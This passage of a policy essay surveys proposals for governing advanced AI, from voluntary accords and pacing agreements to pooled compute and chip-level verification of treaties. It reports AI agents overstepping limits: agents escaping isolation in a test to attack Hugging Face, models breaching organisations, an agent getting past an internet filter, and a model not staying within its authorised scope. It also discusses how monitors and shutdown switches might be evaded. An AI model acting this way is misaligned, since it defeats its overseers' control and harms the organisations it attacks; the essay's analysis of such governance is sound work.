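Some people who share Thierer's enthusiasm for innovation think it is compatible with a narrower kind of precaution. IFP, an American think tank that promotes technological progress, supports deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. It argues that rapid progress may not last unless the risks are reduced, and that paced automation might still bring much faster improvement than today. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the same proposal, under which governments would restrict only development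 work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Its proponents say they aren't certain that the benefits outweigh the downsides, partly because governments may regulate counterproductively, a worry Thierer shares.

A strict regime could also block technologies that would have made people safer. In *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, a summary of his draft, Thierer called blocking further innovation "the greatest existential risk of all". In the published study, he says only that blocking it would create "significant" existential risks. His examples don't establish even this weaker claim. He mentions a robotic exoskeleton that could make a soldier more dangerous or help a paralysed person walk. Blocking it would deprive paralysed people of a real benefit, but that has no obvious bearing on humanity's survival.

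The argument that a worldwide regulator could create existential risk by banning technology needs a plausible case in which the banned technology would have prevented a catastrophe and nothing still permitted could have done the same job. An AI-designed vaccine probably wouldn't qualify, because MIRI's draft agreement leaves drug discovery unrestricted. A general-purpose system that could have found the vaccine in time might qualify, if the specialised tools were too slow.

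Thierer says the other dangers of a strong regulatory regime include repressive surveillance and war. These could be much worse than the loss of a product, and they don't depend on his view of innovation.

### Hanson, Tabarrok and other critics

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is less hostile to governance than Thierer. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a short reply to Bostrom, he complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance but not for new disadvantages. People in the technology world often claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and so on, but Hanson had never seen a data series that showed such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier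 weapons also needed large support teams.

This evidence counts against the claim that the world is already drifting towards Bostrom's "easy nukes". It does much less to answer worries about a race between states or large companies, which have the money and support teams. A flat trend also can't rule out a black ball, which would be a break with the past.

Hanson cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". One extreme and unlikely scenario may call for more governance and another for less, and he thinks weighing them may be very hard. He also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. He proposes improving governance itself, so that people can get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks. Thierer has much less hope for central institutions, even well-designed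 ones.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that black balls exist, but he changes Bostrom's urn so that some balls are antidotes to others. Cheap and fast vaccines, for instance, would be an antidote to home-made pathogens. If every black ball has an antidote, he argues, drawing several balls at once is safer, because the danger and its antidote may come out together.

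For example, suppose the urn holds ten balls, one of them black and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five and then the other five, the two balls land in different draws with probability 5/9, and the black ball is in the earlier draw in half of those cases. The danger therefore arrives without its antidote with probability 5/18, or about 28 per cent. Drawing faster also helps, because it shortens the wait when the antidote comes second.

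In the model, an antidote works from the day somebody invents it. In practice, people have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions, and faster research does little to speed that up. The model's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that every danger has an antidote. An antidote to a superintelligence able to seize power would probably have to be in place beforehand, so a model in which the order of discovery is random gives little reassurance.

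Tabarrok's argument about regulators is stronger. They can't accurately tell dangerous technologies from protective ones, so they will block some of both. The people who obey a ban are also the least worrying ones. Laser enrichment, for example, is a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. He expects that companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply with a United Nations ban on it, but that North Korea might well not. That would leave the method mostly in the hands of people who wanted weapons, so a regime could fail at its purpose and still do harm.

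He also distrusts governments' incentives, whereas Thierer is more concerned with their abilities. Most states could stop subsidising fossil fuels but don't, because the benefits go to concentrated groups while everyone else bears the costs. A world authority with the power to reduce existential risk might likewise use it for something else. The Washington Examiner's *Becoming ungovernable* (2023) makes a similar case, adding that regulators can't foresee most of what AI will do and may favour measures that protect their own positions. Both points are fair, though developers can't foresee what AI will do either and have their own commercial interests.

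Tabarrok concedes more to the other side than Thierer does. When a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that Bostrom's case for surveillance was narrow and conditional, Tabarrok admitted to some sloppy wording but stood by his criticism. In the essay, he accepts that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains, and he credits agreements and monitoring with restraining nuclear weapons. But he is wary of campaigning even for specific rules. In a forum comment, he cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, saying that environmentalists won the legal powers they wanted but governments then used those powers for other purposes.

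### Thierer's alternative

Thierer expects people to improvise solutions as problems appear. He thinks the most important step is to keep governments, developers and professional bodies talking. His model is the direct line that the White House and the Kremlin set up during the Cold War. He thinks regular contact builds trust and gives each side a chance to change course in a crisis.

Thierer's model for AI rules is the internet, which no single authority runs. Engineers in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force propose technical standards, try them out in working software and revise them once there is "rough consensus". Scholars call an arrangement with many overlapping centres of authority polycentric. Thierer wants a similar arrangement for AI, built on the soft law that professional associations of engineers and computer scientists already write. Governance coordinating committees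 would track these efforts but have no regulatory powers. A semi-independent global body might audit AI systems and award seals of approval to developers who follow good practice.

In Thierer's view, small coalitions of countries would fill gaps where the UN is stuck. One of his examples is the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), which published joint principles on technology in 2021. Thierer also wants developers to build their own culture of security, since they are often the first to notice a new risk. He accepts narrow export controls against clearly hostile states, but binding domestic rules worry him too. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, he warned that European and state regulation would squeeze American developers and help China.

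The internet is a doubtful model for safety. The Internet Governance Project also likens AI governance to internet governance, because it sees both technologies as part of one digital system that crosses borders. But a network operator who ignores the internet's protocols can't exchange data with anyone else, so nearly everyone has a reason to follow them. An AI company, by contrast, may release its product sooner if it skips a safety test, while people elsewhere bear much of the risk. Some outside pressure then has to make the company run the test, such as demanding customers, insurers or the threat of legislation. Thierer's other models include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but both depend on treaties between states, and the IAEA sends inspectors.

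Thierer argues that the world can get by without a central authority, citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end within the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. But survival is weak evidence about how great the danger was. Even if the chance of an all-out nuclear war had been one in three, humanity would probably have survived. By the end of the century, countries were also relying on binding treaties and inspectors, not only on dialogue.

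### Voluntary rules in 2026

Events in 2026 tested parts of this programme, mainly in the United States. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days later. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics called the access scheme voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a company that refused, and complained that it had no written standards and no right of appeal. This should trouble people who distrust regulators, because a formal law would normally have provided both.

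In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

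The companies then restrained themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier kinds of training. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

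These decisions are good evidence for Thierer's argument. A company in a fierce commercial race held back a product, and no treaty would have made it act faster. Within about six weeks of the attack, outside investigators published a detailed account that other developers could learn from. People survived the errors and corrected some of them, much as Thierer says they should. But the restraint may not have been entirely voluntary, because California already required the largest developers to report serious incidents and the companies had reason to fear stricter laws.

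Other facts count against him. Both companies already had voluntary safety policies, which had not prevented the breaches. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and on 20 September another agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause, but it alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

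Voluntary promises are easy to withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Thierer argues that rivalry makes binding agreements between states futile. Rivalry puts the same pressure on voluntary restraint between companies, which have no inspectors to confirm that their competitors are holding back too.

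The Internet Governance Project reports that 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The group thinks the idea is incoherent because it would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic, which backed the letter, wants to deny China advanced chips. The criticism has some force, although the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while restricting trade with each other.

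The clearest test of soft law is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises four layers of oversight:

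- controls to monitor its models during training and use, including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

These promises address the failures of the summer fairly directly, and six competitors agreed to them within weeks. Thierer claims this kind of speed as an advantage of soft law. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company's auditor could pass a system that another's would fail, and nobody can force a signatory to act on a bad result. No Chinese developer signed, so on its own the accord does nothing about models such as Kimi K3. It falls well short of Thierer's network of overlapping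 international bodies, and it is too new to have a track record.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The signatories of the AI accord left room for binding rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Almost three weeks before signing, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

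## Proposals between a global halt and voluntary rules

Many people who think pledges are too weak also reject a worldwide halt or a single world regulator. They have proposed several kinds of partial coordination, most of them binding at some point. Such an arrangement can fail because a state or company evades it, or it can work but give someone power that they later abuse. Measures against one danger often make the other worse, so the proposals depend partly on which danger their supporters fear more.

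### Pacing the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories want the US government to help change that, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

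*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. The signatories don't fully agree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new institutions won't sprawl. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies want there to be a way to slow AI development, but it doesn't settle who should control it.

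In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be well short of an existential disaster, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if safeguards don't improve.

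Under his plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example: a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies might also limit their training compute or their use of AI to improve AI.

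The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, this coordination has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Amodei mainly wants to avoid losing control of AI, without giving authoritarian states the lead. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from existing models. MIRI, which proposed the treaty to halt development, thinks the necessary research could take decades. If MIRI is right, a two-year delay would leave most of the danger.

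In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain this belief. Mowshowitz also doubts that the proposed audits would constrain companies, since a company determined to game a risk report probably could. He says companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

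The New Indian Express notes another weakness in the comparison with banking that Amodei uses to support embedded evaluators. Bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the AI company contracts its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact. Legislation could put the evaluators on a public payroll, but this would also give the government a permanent presence inside every leading laboratory.

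A speed limit between countries would be even harder, because satellites cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor. Amodei's model is SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks, which capped missiles that satellites could count.

Other critics think pacing would concentrate power. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. China's state press makes a similar complaint about power among countries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily comparing the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

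The charge that a pacing agreement would be a cartel has some legal basis. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors purely to restrict output, whatever their reasons, and Holland & Knight warn that a court might see a pacing agreement this way. Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. The government would then supervise the arrangement, which makes a secret cartel less likely but strengthens the worry about state control.

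One reply is that pacing rules could apply only to the largest training runs. This would exempt most small developers, but not a start-up that wanted to catch up with the leaders.

The most common objection to slowing American AI development is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' outputs, published techniques and leaked ideas, so they would have less to learn from if American companies released models six months later.

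A cut in compute would cost the United States some of its lead, but perhaps less than people expect. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods are worth another threefold. Effective compute then grows about 13.5-fold a year, and the time lost by giving up half of it is

log 2 ÷ log 13.5 ≈ 0.27 years,

or a little over three months. This ignores the experiments a company couldn't run with fewer chips, so the true cost would be higher. Still, the figures suggest that the United States could begin with modest restrictions before reaching a deal with Beijing. They don't support a long American halt, since China would eventually catch up and need no American work to copy.

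### A pact on warning signs

Evaluators inside American companies can't tell Washington what Chinese companies are doing, or reassure Beijing about a secret American project. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an agreement for this situation. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments won't soon agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI, but that neither gains from a system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a catastrophic biological weapon.

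The pact would therefore cover only the approach to such abilities. The parties would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. They would also agree which development steps must slow or stop when the signs show that a dangerous ability is arriving faster than the safeguards. These steps must slow or stop before the ability arrives, because a model that can already evade control may be too dangerous to stop. Unlike a permanent limit on the pace of development, the pact would not restrict ordinary development until a warning sign appeared.

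Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest. In rough terms, a government that thinks only about its own advantage will comply if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Even a high chance of detection may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring it a decisive and permanent advantage. Wagman's best reply is that an uncontrolled system benefits no one, including the country that builds it, but this argument will deter leaders only if they believe the danger is real.

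She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that uses such pressure to promote its standards against money laundering. The standards are not a treaty, but FATF members assess one another and publish lists of countries with serious failings. Banks then treat business with a listed country as risky, which has pushed many smaller economies to improve. North Korea, however, has been on the blacklist for more than a decade, and a list would put much less pressure on the United States or China, since few banks or suppliers could stop doing business with either.

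The warning signs could multiply, and watching for unusual computing use could mean watching every large data centre, which might worry critics of central control. But the pact wouldn't need a new authority with power over its members, and each government could veto a new warning sign. That veto protects against abuse but also makes the pact slow to adapt, which matters because new training methods can make an old warning sign useless. In an earlier article, Wagman (2026) urged governments to bring in both the people who built AI systems and people with experience of coordinating rivals, and to turn shared risk into binding commitments before a catastrophe.

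### Pooled compute

A more ambitious proposal would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities. This is meant to address the risk that inspections and indicators would miss a secret project. It is also meant to address the risk that, even if they didn't, states with equally capable AI might still compete to give AI control of more of their economies and armies.

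The organisation would start with existing large training centres and merge them over time. It would track chips from the factory to approved sites, and nobody could do AI research above a set compute threshold anywhere else. States would use the resulting models for approved purposes, on computers the organisation monitored. Quotas could give populous countries more computing power than they have now, and members would share the technologies the AI systems produced.

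*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an older plan for a single institution, proposes allowing advanced AI research at only one secure facility in the world and requiring everyone else to stop immediately. Such an institution would be hard to evade and extremely dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. The IOCCR proposal divides the power to stop AI so that capturing the organisation would not be enough to control that power.

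The organisation could respond to violations by limiting a state's access to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Member states would hold separate remote switches that could turn off computing facilities, and a large minority, perhaps 30 per cent of members, could use them even if the organisation objected. A large minority could also pause development. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack a facility, a version of deterrence by sabotage. The facilities would be located far from cities because of this possibility.

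The 30 per cent rule makes it easier to stop a dangerous project, but also easier to blackmail other members. With 100 members, any 30 could switch off a dangerous project, so protecting it would require at least 71 to refuse. But the same 30 could also cut off AI services that everyone else depended on, or threaten to. Requiring 60 members would make blackmail harder, but then only 41 would need to refuse for a dangerous project to continue. The proposal's supporters favour a low threshold because they fear an unstoppable project more than an unnecessary shutdown.

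This is a sensible choice if the aim is to prevent tyranny, since a would-be ruler needs the machines to keep running. But the organisation would have physical custody of the chips. If its leaders, or an AI system under their control, could secretly disable the switches, the states would have no real power to shut the machines down.

The organisation's reach would also grow. If better training methods and better use of finished models each made a given amount of compute three times as effective every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within two years to cover the same capability. Around 100 H100s can do a run of that size in a month, so a monopoly that at first applied to a few giant companies would soon apply to university laboratories too. This is a strong argument for the view that pooled compute is a first step to central control. If the organisation kept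 the threshold unchanged to avoid expanding, it would gradually lose control of dangerous systems.

The plan's institutional model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential to war under a strong executive. National ministers could restrain that executive, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. France proposed the community in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty in April 1951, and the institutions were at work by August 1952. The IOCCR would begin with fast central decisions and later return more of the computing power to states, keeping mainly a monitoring role. The precedent shows that states can pool a strategic industry quickly. It is weaker evidence that rivals such as the United States and China could do so, because the six were neighbours under American protection. The proposal includes checks on concentrated power, but no claim that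 they would remove the danger entirely. The argument for accepting the remaining danger is that, without an agreement, competition would concentrate power in a company or state with fewer checks.

### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment expects no single body to take charge and describes a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Different parts would assess the science, set standards, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and deal with security threats. Membership could vary with the task, so nearly every country might join the scientific work while a few capable states handled military risks. Some rules would become binding law and others would stay voluntary.

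This differs from Thierer's polycentric model mainly in allowing treaties and public agencies. Nobody could capture the whole system by capturing one institution. It is also the closest to what governments are building, which includes a UN scientific panel, separate national laws and a Chinese-American hotline. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that China also wants to build an alternative set of institutions.

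That ambition shows the arrangement's main weakness. The Carnegie Endowment warns that dissatisfied countries can choose whichever forum suits them or create rival ones, and that institutions' responsibilities may overlap or leave gaps. It cites cyberspace as an example of how badly disputes among major powers can fragment such a system. Even if every institution does useful work, the world lacks protection against a dangerous training run unless at least one of them can stop it.

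A regime complex can include strict agreements. Climate governance includes the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, alongside much looser arrangements. The treaty set timetables for phasing out the chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join. A strict treaty on large training runs could similarly sit among weaker AI institutions, but countries would still have to negotiate it, and calling the whole arrangement a regime complex doesn't make that easier. Someone who fears central control could reasonably accept the scientific and standards bodies while opposing the treaty, because joining those bodies need not commit a country to the treaty.

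### Building defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would put less effort into restricting AI and more into defending against attacks. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", with the d standing for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. Societies would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include air filtration and rapid vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge disputed claims. Unlike Tabarrok, who hopes that faster research will produce protections along with dangers, Buterin wants people to choose the protective technologies and build them first.

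Governments, companies and volunteers can all do this work without anyone controlling AI development itself. Buterin's main worry is abuse. He ran nine informal Twitter polls on who should be allowed to monopolise advanced AI, and in every one most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by a company, government or multinational body. His followers aren't a representative sample, but the answers show that some people who like technology fear a single controller more than a delay. On this view, pooling compute would be worse than waiting.

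Defences would be useful even if the fears about superintelligence turned out to be wrong, since hospitals need secure software and cleaner air anyway. They don't require a worldwide agreement, and a country doesn't put itself at a disadvantage by building them first. But they may not be enough. Better air filters can slow the spread of a home-made pathogen, but it is hard to name a defence that would reliably stop an AI system that was much better than its opponents at every kind of planning. A determined state could also keep building such a system while everyone else improved their defences. Some defences could also become intrusive, for instance if health authorities used disease monitoring to track individuals, which is why Buterin favours tools that protect privacy.

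His sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), proposes two measures beyond defence. The first would make the people who build, deploy and use AI liable for the harm it does. If liability proved too weak, the second would allow the world's available computing power to be cut by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would need signed permission every week from each of three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would apply to every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers without switching off everyone else's.

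This prevents favouritism more reliably than the IOCCR's switches, which could target a single project. It also makes the brake very disruptive, since stopping one reckless developer would mean stopping every careful one too. The brake would work only on hardware that contained the control, so governments would have to get the control into nearly all industrial AI chips before an emergency began.

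## Can AI development be monitored across borders?

A government that holds back its own AI companies under a treaty will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Verification means gathering and checking that evidence. Every proposal stricter than a pledge depends on it, including MIRI's ban on large training runs, Wagman's pact on warning signs and Amodei's speed limit.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into four claims that an inspector would need to confirm:

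- the state really used its computers in the way it declared;
- the declared uses obey the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large job;
- there are no undeclared data centres.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have happened. But a state that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim inspectors were worst at checking, so the chance of catching a serious violation is roughly the chance of detecting that this claim is false.

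Inspectors would have to do four things, listed roughly from easiest to hardest: count the chips that factories make, locate the chips already sold, find out what those chips are computing, and search for undeclared sites.

### Counting new chips

Advanced AI chips come from very few places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. The factories also depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a new source is unlikely to appear without warning.

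This makes a registry practical. Each chip would get an identity when it left the factory, and its owners would report every sale and move until it was destroyed. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in much the same way. Ansari rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Governments can already use trade data to look for suspicious flows.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The chips all come from a few known factories, while data centres are hard to find and several modest ones may be able to work together as a large one.

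The advantage could shrink as China builds up its own chip industry. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of how far behind it is. In one, China is generations behind in key equipment, while in another, some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Inspectors could count chips at a Chinese factory as easily as at a Taiwanese one, but only if Beijing let them in. A treaty that included China could therefore survive the growth of Chinese manufacturing, but American export controls might not, since they work by denying China things it can't make.

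### Finding the chips already sold

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still need to be found, even though newer ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the risk depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. If 0.25 per cent of these went missing, about 10,000 chips would be unaccounted for. If they were as fast as H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft agreement allows, in about three days.

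Much of the search for AI chips would be straightforward because, as Barnett notes, relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of them, weighted by performance. The rest would be harder to find, including the chips of small buyers, chips in military facilities that a government won't open to foreigners, and smuggled chips. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is also growing quickly. If governments expected a ban, some might stockpile chips before it began.

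American export controls are the best available evidence on how well states can keep track of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. According to Ansari, Haydn Belfield, who has proposed a non-proliferation treaty for AI chips, judges that the controls have been "mostly successful" and that diversion is relatively small. But smugglers have moved chips through third countries, and any count of smuggled chips is rough because, as Barnett points out, they may leave no formal records for investigators to follow.

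Chip leaks that export controls can tolerate may be too large for a treaty. Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind, so they succeed if they stop most of the chips. An inspector under MIRI's draft agreement would have to account for nearly all of them, and the example of the 10,000 chips suggests that even 99 per cent would not be enough. Export controls also operate mainly at the point of sale, and give officials no built-in way to see where a chip goes afterwards or what its owner does with it.

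Physical inspection could begin at once. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. A less intrusive method is for a trusted server to send each chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years. The timing proves a chip's location only if the chip can keep its identifying key secret. Chips that have never joined the scheme don't reply, so the method works much better for new chips than for old ones.

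### Checking what the chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle check all four claims without the other layers.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
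|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models that a chip has run | Some features exist, but they are probably not secure enough against a determined state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | More computing than the declared work requires | Needs research, plus secure computers to analyse the readings |
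| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a project did | Could start soon; depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, sites and purchases | Already in use; other countries find the results hard to check |

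Features built into chips would give the clearest view of AI development. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. A related feature would let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, which matters because no company wants to give its most valuable secret to a foreign government. But these features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion.

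Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. Inspectors could then check the declared work by repeating part of it. Suppose that a developer submits a record of a training run and that 5 per cent of its segments are false. If inspectors pick 60 segments at random and run them again on a computer both sides trust, they will hit at least one false segment with probability

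1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Researchers haven't yet shown that it would.

Inspectors would also add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. A centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors cannot account for 10 per cent of that, about 10²⁴ FLOP is unexplained, enough for a run at the draft agreement's limit. In a centre ten times as large, the same amount would be 1 per cent of the total.

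The six layers are for rules on "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Three thousand H100s working for three months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. MIRI's draft agreement bans training at a tenth of that and requires approval at a thousandth. The six layers therefore support the claim that states could one day verify a cap near the EU's threshold, but they give much less support to the claim that states could verify MIRI's lower limits.

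Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, is to limit the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a model in use mostly sends out text. The group could therefore still run models for customers but would be very inefficient in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site.

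Ansari's April 2026 survey covers 20 hardware mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Governments could already use several of them, including cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings, site inspections and export controls. One program that classifies jobs on cloud computers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to mislead it. The mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least mature, including meters inside chips that count floating-point operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that stop a chip from doing forbidden work.

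Ansari cites an estimate that full mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A programme that began now might therefore produce results between 2032 and 2034. Devices that inspectors add to existing chips could be ready sooner. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

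Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors instead of technology. Inspectors could work inside data centres and look directly at what the chips were running. If a rival still wasn't convinced, the owner could disconnect the chips and let the inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be very hard to fake and needs no research. But disconnected chips can't do useful work, so a cap that governments had to verify this way would prevent far more useful computing than its text suggested.

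### Looking for hidden sites

None of these devices can monitor a building that inspectors don't know about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He worked on MIRI's draft agreement and supports a halt, so this is a significant admission.

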